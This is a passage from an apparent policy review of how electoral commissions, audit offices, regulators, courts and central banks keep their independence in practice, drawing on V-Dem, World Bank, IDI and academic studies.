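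A commission also needs enough staff and money to do its job. Lundstedt and Edgell (2020), in *Institutions of Electoral Integrity and Clientelism*, use data on more than 160 countries from 1900 to 2016 to study clientelism, in which politicians trade favours for votes. They argue that a commission with enough staff and money makes this trade less worthwhile for voters, parties and candidates, so politicians offer fewer favours. As Langford and colleagues describe the argument, less clientelism then allows the commission to grow stronger. But resources are no substitute for autonomy. In the data Langford and colleagues use, Singapore's election authority has everything it needs to run an election but no autonomy from the government.

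### Whether experts blame the commission for a bad election

Actual independence looks far more important than legal independence in all these studies. In Birch and Van Ham's study, moving from the least to the most autonomous commission raises election quality by 1.3 points on a 0-to-4 scale. But this figure is reliable only if V-Dem's experts judged the commission separately from the election it ran.

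It is hard to judge a commission's autonomy separately from the quality of the election. If a ruling party's agents stuff ballot boxes in remote districts and the police ignore the commission's protests, an expert who sees a fraudulent election and a commission that failed to stop it may conclude that the commission was on the government's side. A lack of money can also look like bias. Robert Pastor has pointed out that people in poor countries easily mistake a technical failure, such as missing ballot papers, for an attempt to steal the election.

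V-Dem's question makes this more likely because experts have to consider, for its middle answers, whether the commission's bias affected the result. Their rating of the commission therefore already includes a judgment about the election. V-Dem also gives its election questions to specialists on the country's elections and parties, so the same person can rate both the commission and the fraud.

Birch and Van Ham exclude the commission's autonomy from their measure of election quality so that they don't count the same answer twice, but the ratings of both autonomy and election quality still come from V-Dem's experts. Following each country over time doesn't solve this problem if an expert rates everything more harshly after one bad election.

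The separate dataset that Langford and colleagues use provides a partial check, because other researchers compiled its records of concern and violence. Each additional point of autonomy was associated with about 46% lower odds of widespread concern about an election, and with 44% lower odds within the same country over time. In their conclusion, Langford and colleagues link only a commission's resources to confidence in elections, but their results show a stronger relationship for autonomy. Autonomy had no overall relationship with violence, which is easier to observe than unfairness, although in democracies more autonomous commissions were associated with less violence.

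The relationship between autonomy and election quality is probably real, since it does not depend entirely on one group of experts. The estimate of 1.3 points is more doubtful. Concern about an election is also a matter of opinion, and a commission's reputation for bias is one of its causes.

### Falling autonomy since 2000

Using V-Dem's ratings, Nord, Medzihorsky and Lindberg (2024), in *Democracy's Core Institution*, found that the autonomy of electoral commissions had fallen significantly in 42 countries by 2023, 31 of which were autocracies by then. Of the eight aspects of elections they examined, only the overall freedom and fairness of elections fell in more countries (45).

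The method tends to find declines because it compares a commission's rating in 2023 with its highest rating between 2000 and 2022. It counts a decline if the 2023 rating is lower and the margins of uncertainty do not overlap. A commission that rose from 1 to 3 and then slipped back to 2 could therefore count as declining even though it was more autonomous than in 2000. The average country's score for clean elections barely changed over the period, so the 42 declines do not amount to a worldwide collapse.

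Nord and colleagues also report that commission autonomy separates democracies from autocracies more clearly than any other aspect of elections, and call commissions "a bedrock of electoral integrity". This finding is partly circular, because V-Dem uses the quality of elections to decide whether a country is a democracy, and commission autonomy is one of the ratings in its clean elections score. A sharp fall in autonomy can therefore help move a country into the autocratic group.

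Commissions can gain autonomy as well as lose it. Between 2000 and 2023, autonomy improved significantly in 35 of the 80 periods when a country was becoming more democratic, and fell in 39 of the 82 when a country was becoming less democratic. Governments seem to strengthen or weaken the commission as part of a wider political change, and few need to change its legal model to do so.

More recent figures show the same trend. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, count 22 countries where the quality of elections was deteriorating in 2025 and seven where it was improving, compared with 11 and 31 in 2005. Latinoamérica21's *Voting is no longer enough* counts 25 countries with significant losses of commission autonomy. The figure of 42 included every country that was significantly below its own best year since 2000, so the lower number is not evidence of a recovery.

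Recent interference can also take time to appear in the data. The V-Dem Institute updates its election ratings only for years when a country holds a national election. The United States declined sharply on V-Dem's other measures of democracy in 2025, but its election ratings did not change because it held no national election that year. If a government takes over its electoral commission shortly after winning an election, the commission's autonomy rating may stay the same until the next national election.

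## National audit offices: budgets, staff and access to records

A government can weaken a national audit office by cutting its budget, stopping it from hiring, or withholding the records that auditors need, all without amending the office's statute or dismissing its head. The office keeps its legal independence but examines less of what the government does. Turnover rates and most legal indices would not show the change.

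### What audit offices do and what they need

National audit offices are also called supreme audit institutions, or SAIs. Financial audits check whether the government's accounts are accurate, compliance audits check whether officials followed the law, and performance audits check whether a programme worked and was worth its cost. Courts of accounts, such as those in France and Spain, can also hold officials personally liable for mismanaging public money. Indonesia, Japan and South Korea have audit boards that decide collectively.

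The audit offices' international association, INTOSAI, has set out what they need in two declarations. Under the Lima Declaration of 1977, the law should guarantee an audit office's independence and a supreme court should protect it from interference. The Mexico Declaration of 2007 turned this into eight principles, which OECD/IDI's *Strengthening the Independence of Supreme Audit Institutions* (2026), a joint study by the OECD and the INTOSAI Development Initiative (IDI), summarises:

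- an effective legal framework that governments apply in practice
- secure tenure and legal immunity for the office's leaders in their normal duties
- a broad mandate and full discretion in carrying it out
- unrestricted access to information
- the right and duty to report
- freedom to decide what reports contain and when to publish them
- effective follow-up of recommendations
- control over money and administration, with adequate staff and funds

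INTOSAI cannot compel governments to follow its principles on the independence of audit offices. Only two of the principles, on access to information and on resources, concern what audit offices need to do their work, and audit offices report some of their worst problems in these areas.

### How a small cut can stop an audit

Suppose an audit office asks for $10 million: $7 million for salaries, $1 million for rent and computers, and $2 million for travel, outside experts and the other costs of carrying out audits. The finance ministry allows $9 million. The office can't quickly dismiss staff or leave its building, so the whole cut comes out of the last $2 million. A 10% budget cut has halved the money for carrying out audits. If the ministry then holds back half of the remaining $1 million until the final month of the year, the auditors have $500,000 for these costs in the first eleven months.

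A ministry that controls the audit office's budget can stop an audit without naming it. Inspecting a road project in four provinces costs more than checking a ministry's books in the capital, so an office short of money may drop the road project on its own.

Limits on staff and records can have the same effect. An office with no engineers can check that a contractor's invoices add up, but not whether the road is as thick as the contract requires. If the ministry withholds the contract, the auditors can't check the price either. (A body overseeing AI companies would depend on their records in a similar way, as discussed in "What the evidence implies for AI oversight bodies".)

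### The World Bank's index

The World Bank's *Supreme Audit Institutions Independence Index 2021 Global Synthesis Report* (2021) covers 118 of the Bank's borrowing countries. Between October 2019 and May 2021, Bank staff scored each country's audit office on ten indicators, giving 1 if the office met the standard, 0.5 if it partly did and 0 if it did not. They based the scores on laws, audit reports and earlier assessments, and used their own judgment where practice seemed to differ from the rules. They did not discuss the scores with the audit offices.

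The Bank doesn't sort its indicators into law and practice. The labels below are based on its scoring instructions.

| Indicator | What earns full marks | Law or practice | Average | Countries with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal framework | The constitution protects the office and its head, and the government complies | Mostly law | 0.66 | 49 |
| Appointment of the head | The legislature confirms the choice, or a broad panel makes it | Both | 0.58 | 46 |
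| Financial autonomy | The office proposes its budget, receives the approved money and can appeal to the legislature | Both | 0.49 | 28 |
| Types of audit | The office carries out all three types | Practice | 0.73 | 62 |
| Operational autonomy | The law lets the office run itself, and this seems to work | Both | 0.75 | 64 |
| Staffing autonomy | The office decides whom it employs and what it pays them | Mostly law | 0.50 | 22 |
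| Mandate | The office may audit everything in the national budget | Mostly law | 0.83 | 83 |
| Choice of audits | The office alone decides what to audit and how | Mostly law | 0.86 | 86 |
| Access to records | The office has a legal right to all records and gets them | Both | 0.82 | 78 |
| Reporting | The office reports every year, without interference, and the public can read the report | Both | 0.80 | 78 |

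The average score was 7.01 out of 10. Only Seychelles and South Africa scored 10, and 29 countries scored 5.5 or less. Audit offices scored highest on their formal powers and lowest on money and staff. Most governments let the office choose what to audit but keep some control over its funding.

Since most indicators combine law and practice, the total score can't be used to measure the gap between them. On financial autonomy, for instance, an office gets half marks if the government gives it much less than it asked for, or if it is well funded but has no right to appeal to the legislature. Under the instructions, however, assessors must compare any cut with cuts elsewhere in the budget, which helps to separate pressure on the auditors from ordinary austerity.

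The scores for access to records are more informative. A country scores 0 if its audit office has no legal right to the records, and 0.5 if the office has the right but does not get everything in practice. Two countries scored 0 and 38 scored 0.5. So 116 countries granted the right, but in about a third of them the audit office did not get all the records.

The true share may be higher. The Bank's reviewers noted that auditors in most countries had issued "modified" opinions, meaning that they could not fully vouch for the accounts, because of limits on the information they could obtain. That is at least 60 of the 118 countries, but only 40 lost marks for access, so at least 20 countries with full marks must have had this problem. However, some of the missing records may never have existed, because ministries kept poor books.

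China, Russia and Azerbaijan are in the second-highest of the Bank's five bands, above Chile and Costa Rica. An audit office in an authoritarian state can have a broad mandate, publish reports every year and catch dishonest local officials, all of which may suit the country's rulers. The index does not measure whether the office could investigate those rulers.

The World Bank repeated the exercise in 2023. El-Chami's *Perspectives from the World Bank on SAI Independence through the Independence Index* reports progress on transparency and operational autonomy but continuing problems with money and staff. The Bank's short summary of 120 countries, *Supreme Audit Institutions*, gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the progress was. The summary also links stronger independence to less corruption. In the 2021 data, the correlation between the index and a measure of perceived corruption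 was only 0.22, so the index accounts for about 5% of the variation.

### What the audit offices report

Every three years, IDI surveys audit offices around the world, including those in rich countries that the Bank does not score. Its *Global SAI Stocktaking Report 2023* (2023) draws on 166 offices' answers to about 170 main questions.

Governments seem to interfere with audit offices' budgets far more often than with their heads. IDI's *Institutional Capacities* (2023) reports that 80% of offices have legal protection for the head, covering dismissal, immunity and security of tenure. Only 10% said that the executive had interfered with the head's work in 2021–2023. But 44%, or 73 offices, reported interference in their budgets, such as cuts to proposed budgets and withheld or late payments.

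About three-quarters of national audit offices (74%) send their budget request to the finance ministry, which is one of the bodies they audit. The ministry decides the amount before the legislature sees it. Only 20% of offices send their request straight to the legislature. Once the legislature has approved the budget, only 41% are fully free to manage the money.

Shortages of money and staff tend to occur together. Fifty-three percent of the offices said they had enough money. Of these, 60% considered their staff adequate in both numbers and skills, compared with 10% of the offices that were short of money. Poor countries may lack both money and trained accountants, so these figures don't show that governments deliberately underfund their auditors.

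Earlier rounds of the survey produced very different figures for some questions. The table combines the 2023 results with those in IDI's *SAI Independence* (2020) and two older figures that the World Bank cites for budget interference.

| | 2014 | 2017 | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference in the budget | 41% | 64% | 40% | 44% |
| Full and timely access to information | – | 70% | 44% | 46% |
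| Full freedom to publish reports | – | – | 71% | 66% |

Budget interference probably did not rise by half in three years and then fall back in the next three, since different offices answer in each round and the questions vary. The 2020 figure is for "major" interference in spending the budget, while the 2023 figure also covers cuts to the budget request. IDI's accounts of the trend also conflict, as the 2023 chapter describes the level of interference as unchanged from 2020 and the executive summary describes it as higher. It is safer to conclude that at least two-fifths of offices have reported interference in every round.

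The fall in access to information between 2017 and 2020 is also suspiciously large, but access has not recovered since. The share of offices with full access rose slightly by 2023, yet the average access score fell by three points because some offices that used to get most of what they requested now get little or nothing. IDI considered whether COVID-19 emergency restrictions were to blame, but found no clear difference in access between offices that had audited pandemic spending and those that had not. Access was better in countries where officials apply the law impartially, which suggests a longer-standing problem.

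IDI combines answers on all eight Mexico principles into an index, which was 73 out of 100 in 2023. The index fell by one point among offices that answered both of the last two surveys. IDI stresses that this was the third decline in a row, but a one-point change in self-reported scores is weak evidence that independence declined. IDI's *Independent SAIs Work Stream Operational Plan 2026* (2025) scheduled the launch of the next survey for 2026.

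### Where the index and the survey disagree

IDI groups its published results by region and income, so they can't be matched with the World Bank's scores country by country. Both organizations find that money is a weak point, and both put French-speaking Africa near the bottom. That region has 13 of the 29 countries in the Bank's lowest band.

The World Bank's scores and the INTOSAI Development Initiative's (IDI) survey results conflict on access to records. The Bank gave its nine countries in the Middle East and North Africa an average of 0.89 for access, the second-highest of any region, and gave Latin America and the Caribbean 0.85. In IDI's 2020 survey, conducted while the Bank was scoring, Arab and Latin American offices reported the most serious obstacles to getting information.

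Differences in which countries each group includes may explain part of this. The survey's Arab group, for example, includes Saudi Arabia, which the Bank did not score. The Bank's method probably contributes too. Its instructions suggest judging access in practice from the auditor-general's remarks in audit reports. If the auditor-general thinks it unwise to complain in public, the assessor finds no complaint and may award full marks. I would trust the offices' own answers more on this question, because the offices know which requests ministries refused.

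Audit offices may underreport or overreport financial interference. IDI warns that an office may not regard late payments as interference if they happen every year. An office may also count as interference a cut that every ministry suffered. Budget records for the office and other public bodies could show whether payments were late and whether a cut singled out the office, but neither the index nor the survey publishes these records for each country. (The section "How actual independence is measured" covers the general problems of self-report.)

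Donor support makes the data harder to interpret. IDI reports that 83% of audit offices in developing countries received outside support in 2020–2022. An office with donor-funded computers and training may report adequate resources even if its own finance ministry gives it very little. As with courts, a government may also strengthen the law mainly to satisfy donors.

The data also do not show that outside support makes offices more independent. El-Chami writes that the first index, in 2021, found greater improvement at offices with sustained donor support, but there were no earlier scores from which to measure improvement. And donors may choose to support offices whose governments already want reform.

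Income is far from decisive for an audit office's independence, but a government with little money has less to give its auditors. The World Bank found a correlation of 0.34 between independence and national income per head, called this insignificant, and described independence as "a simple matter of choice for a country". That conclusion is too strong, because a correlation of that size in a sample of 118 countries would normally be statistically significant. IDI's survey also found that offices in richer countries had more financial and administrative autonomy.

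### Pressures that the law doesn't capture

The 2026 study by the OECD and IDI examined how audit offices interact with the people around them. It draws on data from 95 countries, including questionnaires from 50 audit offices, regional workshops and a survey of 1,700 legal experts outside government. Between October 2024 and September 2025, the researchers also held 91 interviews in Indonesia, Jamaica, Jordan, Liberia, Morocco, Paraguay and Spain. They spoke to auditors, ministers' officials, members of parliament, journalists, academics, donors and campaigners.

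When the 50 offices named what interfered with their independence, 57% of their answers concerned the law and 43% concerned informal factors such as political habits and relationships. When they named what strengthened it, 58% of their answers concerned informal factors. The offices therefore regard the law as important, since they blame bad laws for much of their trouble, but they rely heavily on allies and reputation for protection.

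The interviews describe several ways to deprive an office of the means to work:

- **Staff.** Where auditors belong to the general civil service, rules set by the executive often govern hiring and pay. Some interviewees said that careers also depended on informal networks with links to politicians.
- **Records.** A constitution may let auditors follow all public money while secrecy or data-protection laws keep them away from the files. Some countries require private firms to audit state-owned companies, which takes those companies' accounts out of the audit office's reach.
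- **Time.** Members of parliament may request audits to embarrass their opponents, and each request takes staff away from work that the office had planned.
- **Extra duties.** Some governments have given audit offices new tasks, such as auditing political parties, without the money to do them. The office then has to ask the government for more money or neglect its older work.

Extra duties are the hardest of these to recognise as pressure, because a wider mandate looks like a sign of trust and would raise the office's score on an index that rewards broad powers. OECD/IDI also warn that an office that helps design the government's anti-corruption controls later has to audit its own work.

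Some offices have found ways to limit this dependence. South Africa's auditor-general sets job requirements and hires staff outside the general rules for the public service. In Indonesia, the audit board and the House of Representatives follow an agreed procedure for preparing, reviewing and approving the board's budget. This makes the process more predictable, but it also gives politicians in the House a say over the board's funding.

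Interviewees most valued the office's relationship with people who would defend it in public. Legislators, civic groups and donors are more likely to do so if they trust its work, and a government risks more criticism by attacking an office that people respect. OECD/IDI therefore call reputation a key safeguard. The argument is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from the perceptions of people who work with audit offices. An office may also have a good reputation because the government has left it alone to do good work.

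### Complaints and a case from São Tomé

IDI investigates threats to audit offices and can issue public statements. It opened 18 cases between 2018 and 2025, of which nine were in Europe, five in Africa and four in Latin America and the Caribbean. None came through the Arab, Asian or Pacific groups. Yet European offices score above the world average for independence in IDI's survey, while Arab offices have been among the lowest. The count is probably higher where offices feel free to complain.

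From these cases and the interviews, OECD/IDI identify a common sequence in which an office's reputation is attacked before its leaders are removed, its law is weakened or its budget is cut. Such attacks could serve as an early warning. But all 18 cases had become serious enough to investigate, so they can't show how often such attacks go no further.

In August 2023 the National Assembly of São Tomé and Príncipe voted by 35 to 19 to rewrite the law governing the Court of Accounts. The new law took effect the following month despite concerns about the court's independence. IDI and the International Monetary Fund then jointly assessed the law, examining how the court's powers worked in practice and whether they fitted with other laws, such as those on public procurement. The assessment informed new conditions in the IMF's lending programme for the country.

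The court thus gained an ally in the lender, which the government could not easily ignore while it needed the loan. Few audit offices in richer countries could call on a lender in this way.

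## What makes legal guarantees hold

Governments with similar laws treat their independent bodies very differently, so whether a guarantee holds must depend on more than its wording. Researchers have tested other influences, including the rule of law, the number of veto players, press freedom and the age of the body. Most of these tests cover western European regulators, courts or central banks, and there is much less evidence on electoral commissions and audit offices.

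### The rule of law and veto players

In a country with a strong rule of law, officials obey the law as other citizens do, and courts can enforce it against the government. Hanretty and Koop expected this to protect regulators too. Regulators often decide individual cases and impose penalties, as courts do, so a government used to obeying judges may tolerate regulators too. Courts can also help directly, since the dismissed head of a regulator can get the job back only if a court hears the case and the government complies.

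Veto players protect a regulator by making it harder for politicians to punish or reward it. If a minister in a single-party government wants to cut an energy regulator's powers, only party colleagues have to agree. In a three-party coalition, two other parties must also agree, and one of them may like the regulator's decisions.

Hanretty and Koop tested both ideas on 87 regulators in 17 western European countries, using the scores for actual independence they had built from the tenures of 321 agency heads. They measured the rule of law with a World Bank index that combines 77 indicators from 31 sources, and they averaged the number of veto players over each agency's lifetime.

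Legal independence alone barely predicts actual independence, as the correlation between the two is only 0.03. But when Hanretty and Koop control for the rule of law, veto players, population, national income, how closely business coordinates in the agency's country, and the political importance of the agency's field, agencies with more legal independence are significantly more independent in practice.

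The table shows each coefficient in that model multiplied by its predictor's standard deviation. This is the change in actual independence associated with a typical difference in that predictor.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Standard deviation | Effect of a typical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of law | 1.400 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Legal independence | 1.118 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Veto players | 0.171 | 1.40 | 0.24 |

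The scores for actual independence have a standard deviation of 0.82. A typical difference in the statute is therefore associated with about 30% of a typical difference in practice, and a typical difference in the rule of law, roughly that between Spain and Britain, with about two-thirds of one. The ranking of the other two predictors, the statute and veto players, depends on the model. In a simpler model with only these three predictors, veto players rank above the statute, at 0.28 against 0.23.

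### How the law can matter when the raw correlation is zero

Adding controls to a model can reveal a hidden relationship when the predictor tends to occur alongside something that has the opposite effect. In western Europe, strong statutes seem to be more common where other conditions are less favourable to independence. Gilardi and Maggetti report that regulators have more legal independence in countries with fewer veto players. The median legal score was above 0.6 in Italy and below 0.3 in Germany and Austria, where the rule of law is stronger.

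Four invented regulators show how the effects of the statute and the rule of law can cancel out. Their scores for actual independence use Hanretty and Koop's coefficients, with everything else held equal.

| Regulator | Rule of law | Legal independence | Actual independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X, telecoms | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.83 |
| Country X, energy | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.06 |
| Country Y, telecoms | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.94 |
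| Country Y, energy | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.17 |

In each country, the regulator with the stronger statute is more independent in practice, by about 0.22. But across all four regulators, the correlation between legal and actual independence is zero, because Country X has stronger statutes but a weaker rule of law. Someone who compared the statutes without accounting for the rule of law would conclude that they make no difference.

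Courts show a similar pattern, since countries with weak courts have more reason to write strong guarantees for them. But a relationship that appears only after adjustment depends heavily on the adjustments being right. If the model omits another factor associated with strong statutes, such as pressure from investors, the coefficient on the law could be too high or too low. The evidence on the rule of law also comes from only 17 cases, because all the regulators in a country, 87 in total, share that country's score.

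Hanretty and Koop's results mostly held when they changed the measures. The same predictors were significant with Gilardi's original legal scores, and the results were similar with a different measure of the rule of law. But as noted earlier, the coefficient on legal independence loses its significance when the vulnerability measure uses a limit longer than six months.

Coincidence may explain part of this. At the average turnover rate of 0.19 a year, about 9.5% of six-month periods would contain a change of head by chance, close to the average vulnerability score of 9%. Many of the departures that the measure treats as political may therefore have been unrelated to the new government. A twelve-month limit would count about twice as many of these unrelated departures, which could hide a real relationship. The original result could also have been partly luck.

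Regulators in politically important fields were no less independent than others, and coordination between firms had no clear relationship with the combined score. Regulators in larger countries were more independent, perhaps because politicians and regulators in small countries are more likely to know one another. Hanretty and Koop suspect that the result for country size arose because their dataset was too small for the analysis.

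### What a better statute could do for Greece

Greece's financial markets regulator scores about 2.25 points lower than Germany's, BaFin, on Hanretty and Koop's scale of actual independence. They find that to close the gap, Greece would have to become as law-abiding as Norway and also give its regulator the third-strongest statute in the sample.

The statute could not do this alone. Legal independence ranges from 0 to 0.99 in the data, so the coefficients imply that replacing the weakest statute with the strongest would add about 1.1 points, half of what Greece needs. Moving from the weakest rule of law to the strongest would add about 1.8 points, and moving from the fewest veto players to the most would add about 0.9. Gilardi and Maggetti found that BaFin was one of the agencies with more independence in practice than on paper, so it did not reach its level through its statute.

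Hanretty and Koop are still optimistic, because parliament can rewrite a statute in a session and nobody knows how to improve the rule of law that quickly, so the statute is worth improving even if its effect is modest. But the countries that most need a guarantee should expect the least protection overall. Hanretty and Koop cite a 2010 study by Jacint Jordana and Carles Ramió, which found that regulators in Latin America were on average less independent than those in western Europe, as the difference in the rule of law would suggest.

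### Where several parties share power

Countries where a guarantee of independence is easy to keep may also need it less. In *Making regulatory agencies independent is not always a recipe for better decision-making*, Jordana and Rosas (2014) studied banking regulators in 81 countries. They found that independence helped to prevent banking crises where political power was concentrated, as in a presidential system with a weak parliament, but made no difference where many parties and institutions shared power.

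Their explanation is that divided power already prevents impulsive decisions, because so many people have to agree. They add that an agency that feels completely safe may become complacent, while one that a strong government could abolish has a reason to work hard. The study measured banking crises, not interference, so it doesn't contradict the finding that veto players protect regulators. But it does suggest that independence is often not most secure where it would achieve the most.

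### Age, reputation and professional networks

In his 2007 study of regulators, Martino Maggetti also considered their age. He scored their actual independence on several indicators besides the tenure of their heads, including how often people moved between the agency and politics, how often the two were in contact, and how much politicians influenced the agency's budget. Gathering this much detail limited him to 16 regulators, too few for ordinary statistics to establish much. The weak relationship between law and practice described earlier comes from these 16 cases. Its margin of error is so wide that each extra point of legal independence could go with anything from less actual independence to a full point more.

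Maggetti instead used fuzzy-set analysis, a method for finding which combinations of conditions lead to an outcome. Each regulator gets a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to a set, such as "regulators with strong statutes" or "regulators that are independent in practice". If strong statutes were sufficient for independence, every regulator would score at least as high on independence in practice as on its statute. Sweden's financial regulator scored lower, since it had a strong statute and little independence. If strong statutes were necessary, no regulator would score higher on independence in practice than on its statute, but BaFin did. Researchers allow a few exceptions when they apply these tests, and Maggetti concluded that legal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient.

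The method can also combine conditions. A regulator's score for having both of two conditions is the lower of its two scores, and its score for having at least one of them is the higher. In Gilardi and Maggetti's summary of the results, regulators tended to be independent of politicians if they were old, or if they had both several veto players around them and a strong statute. For example, a hypothetical regulator might score 0.2 for age, 0.8 for veto players and 0.7 for its statute. The combination of veto players and statute scores 0.7, which is higher than the 0.2 for age, so the regulator should score at least 0.7 for actual independence. If its score for veto players were only 0.3, the predicted minimum would fall to 0.3.

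This suggests that a strong statute helps most when a government cannot act alone, much as Melton and Ginsburg found for judges. Gilardi and Maggetti treat the findings as early indications, which seems right because there were only 16 regulators to cover the eight possible combinations of three conditions.

The evidence that age makes agencies more independent is weaker still. An old agency has had time to train staff, win allies and make interference look improper. But governments may have abolished agencies that annoyed them, in which case those that survive either resisted ministers successfully or never tried. Hanretty and Koop tested age on their 87 regulators and found no significant effect, though they note that a proper test would need to follow agencies over time.

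If age does help, reputation is one likely reason. Hanretty and Koop point to Daniel Carpenter's history of American government agencies in the decades around 1900, which traced the agencies' freedom to the reputations they built among many different groups. A politician who attacks such an agency also annoys its supporters. But Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025), in *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?*, argue that most regulators, unlike courts and central banks, have no visible group of supporters, because their standing rests on expertise that few voters notice. They think this leaves regulators vulnerable when a populist leader calls them an unaccountable elite, and they cite attacks on regulators in Hungary, Poland, Brazil and Turkey.

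Professional networks could provide other allies. European regulators meet their foreign counterparts to agree on common standards, often without ministers present. A regulator can then tell its own government that a decision follows an agreed international standard, and foreign colleagues may protest if ministers overrule it. According to Hanretty and Koop's summary, membership of European networks was another of the influences Maggetti found. But governments can cut these ties, and a regulator that is already independent may find it easier to join. Yesilkagit and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish how well networks or reputation work as defences.

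### Press freedom, democracy and corruption

For courts, the most direct evidence comes from *Judicial Independence* (Hayo and Voigt, 2023), a study of what causes the gap. It compares the independence that constitutions promised with what judges actually had, in courts around the world from 1950 to 2018. Courts very often had less independence than the constitution promised.

Hayo and Voigt found that the gap tended to shrink with more veto players, more press freedom and more democracy, and to grow with more corruption. Each of these patterns has a plausible explanation. A minister who fears criticism will hesitate to pressure a judge if newspapers are likely to report it. In a democracy, the governing party also knows it may soon be in opposition and need a fair hearing. Corrupt officials have more to lose from an honest court, and judges who take bribes are easier to control.

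The gap can also shrink because legal guarantees weaken. Suppose a country's constitution scores 0.9 for its guarantees of judicial independence and its courts score 0.5 in practice. If the government then amends the constitution and the legal score falls to 0.6, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, but judges are no freer than before. Some factors that predict a small gap could therefore do so by keeping legal guarantees weak.

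Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Independent judges protect journalists from censorship and convict corrupt officials, so a free press and low corruption may result from independent courts as well as support them, and the same is true of democracy. The finding on veto players is easier to interpret, because the number of parties in government depends largely on the electoral system and voters, and judges have little influence on either. It also agrees with the results for regulators, which came from different countries and measures.

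### Where central bank reform lowered inflation

Central bank research examines where legal reform changed results. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work?*, argue that governments rarely run up high inflation by mistake. The policies behind it usually benefit somebody, such as firms that get cheap credit, and a new law does not remove the beneficiaries' influence. Whether reform works should then depend on how far other institutions constrain the government.

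In their model, a lobby that gains from inflation pays a politician to allow it. The politician gives some weight, *w*, to citizens' welfare, and this weight is higher where constraints are stronger. Reform adds a penalty for causing inflation. In simplified form:

inflation = lobby's benefit − (*w* × harm to citizens + penalty) ÷ (1 − *w*)

If the result is negative, inflation is zero. With invented values of 10 for the benefit, 10 for the harm, and a penalty that rises from 0 to 2 with the reform, the model gives:

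| Constraints | *w* | Inflation before reform | Inflation after reform | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0 | 3.3 |
| Strong | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under strong constraints, the lobby could not buy inflation even before the reform. In Britain, for example, inflation was already low when the Bank of England became independent in 1998. The lobby can easily afford to compensate the politician for the penalty when constraints are weak. Acemoglu and colleagues cite Zimbabwe, which in 1995 gave its central bank control of its own budget and a sole duty to control inflation. Hyperinflation followed some years later, as Robert Mugabe's government ran out of other ways to reward its supporters.

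Acemoglu and colleagues tested the idea on 52 countries between 1972 and 2005, leaving out Africa and the former socialist states. They used an index of constraints on the executive to sort the countries into 8 with weak constraints, 25 with medium and 19 with strong. Among the 40 countries that reformed their central banks, inflation fell significantly after reform where constraints were medium but did not change where they were weak or strong.

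The estimated fall in inflation is 24 percentage points from the sample's average of 58%, which a few hyperinflations pull up. From the median of 8%, the same method gives a fall of 11 points, which would mean falling prices. The direction of the estimated fall is therefore more reliable than its size.

The difference between countries with medium and strong constraints held up in most of the tests, but the difference between those with medium and weak constraints did not. When countries were sorted by the rule of law or control of corruption instead, inflation fell about as much in the long run in the weak group as in the medium one. One part of the model also does not fit the data, because inflation was generally higher in the medium group than in the weak one.

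Acemoglu and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Governments often reformed the central bank as part of a larger attack on inflation, as Argentina did when it also tied its currency to the dollar, and in several countries inflation was already falling. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for such declines in the five years before each reform and found no sign that they explained the result for the medium group as a whole.

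### What politicians did instead

Acemoglu and colleagues tested for the seesaw effect by checking whether government spending, another way of rewarding supporters, rose after reform. In countries with medium constraints, where inflation had fallen, spending rose by about 1% of national income immediately after reform and by about 5% in the long run. In their main results, they found no such rise for the other two groups, and the budget deficit did not change significantly in any group.

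In the 1970s President Misael Pastrana of Colombia, who had won a disputed election, could order the central bank to lend cheaply to favoured firms. President Ernesto Samper needed support just as badly in the mid-1990s, after news broke that a drug cartel had given him money. By then the central bank was independent, so he relied more on pay rises for public employees and on military spending. The central bank raised interest rates to offset much of the effect on inflation.

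The guarantee held in Colombia in the sense that the bank made its own decisions and even worked against the president's policy. Extra government spending undoes only some of what reformers hoped to gain from the guarantee, whereas appointing a loyal governor undermines the bank's independence itself. The spending result is less robust than the inflation result, and governments may have spent more for other reasons, such as higher tax revenue after inflation fell.

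### The European Central Bank study

A newer study provides stronger evidence that legal reform works. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, one of whom works at the European Central Bank (ECB), examined 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. They measured the results of reform by excess money growth and credibility. Excess money growth is the growth of the money supply minus the growth of the economy, and over long periods it tends to push up prices. Credibility is how close inflation stays to the central bank's announced target.

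They estimated how both measures changed in each year after a reform. Because a government might strengthen the law when inflation was about to change anyway, they used reforms in neighbouring countries as an instrument, much as Ioannidou and colleagues did for the choice of governor. After ten years, countries that had strengthened the law had slower excess money growth and more credible central banks. The effects were significant in democracies but not in autocracies.

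The size of the effect is unclear. Jung and colleagues say that a one-percentage-point rise in the legal index cuts excess money growth by 21% and raises credibility by almost 15% after ten years. But an ECB blog post on the research, as reported by the Cyprus Mail, links a 6% gain in credibility to the average reform, which raises the index by "20 basis points". These figures are inconsistent on any obvious reading of the units. The instrument also has the weakness described earlier, that a crisis can hit a whole region at once.

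This result seems to conflict with Ioannidou and colleagues' finding that legal independence had no significant relationship with inflation once they accounted for the governor. This may be partly because the law does more than protect governors. Jung and colleagues found that the provisions behind the effect included clear objectives, rules for settling disputes with the government, and limits on lending to it. If enforced, a legal limit on lending restrains a governor loyal to the government as well as an independent one. Reform could therefore improve results even if governments kept appointing allies.

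Jung and colleagues tested actual independence using governors' turnover rates, which had no significant relationship with money growth or credibility. They attribute this to the many governors who leave for reasons unrelated to politics.

Both central bank studies found that reform has less effect where nothing else restrains the government, although they used different criteria to identify those countries. Both also found that it has little effect where something else already controls inflation. Jung and colleagues found no significant effect in countries with fixed exchange rates, whose inflation largely follows that of the country they tie their currency to. The effect was largest in countries with public debt above 90% of national income, where governments are most tempted to have the central bank pay their bills.

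### Treaties, lenders and other outside anchors

Treaties and loan conditions, like fixed exchange rates, are outside anchors. They deter interference because a government that interferes faces consequences abroad. Strong central bank laws were more closely linked to independent governors in countries joining the EU or borrowing from the IMF, as described earlier.

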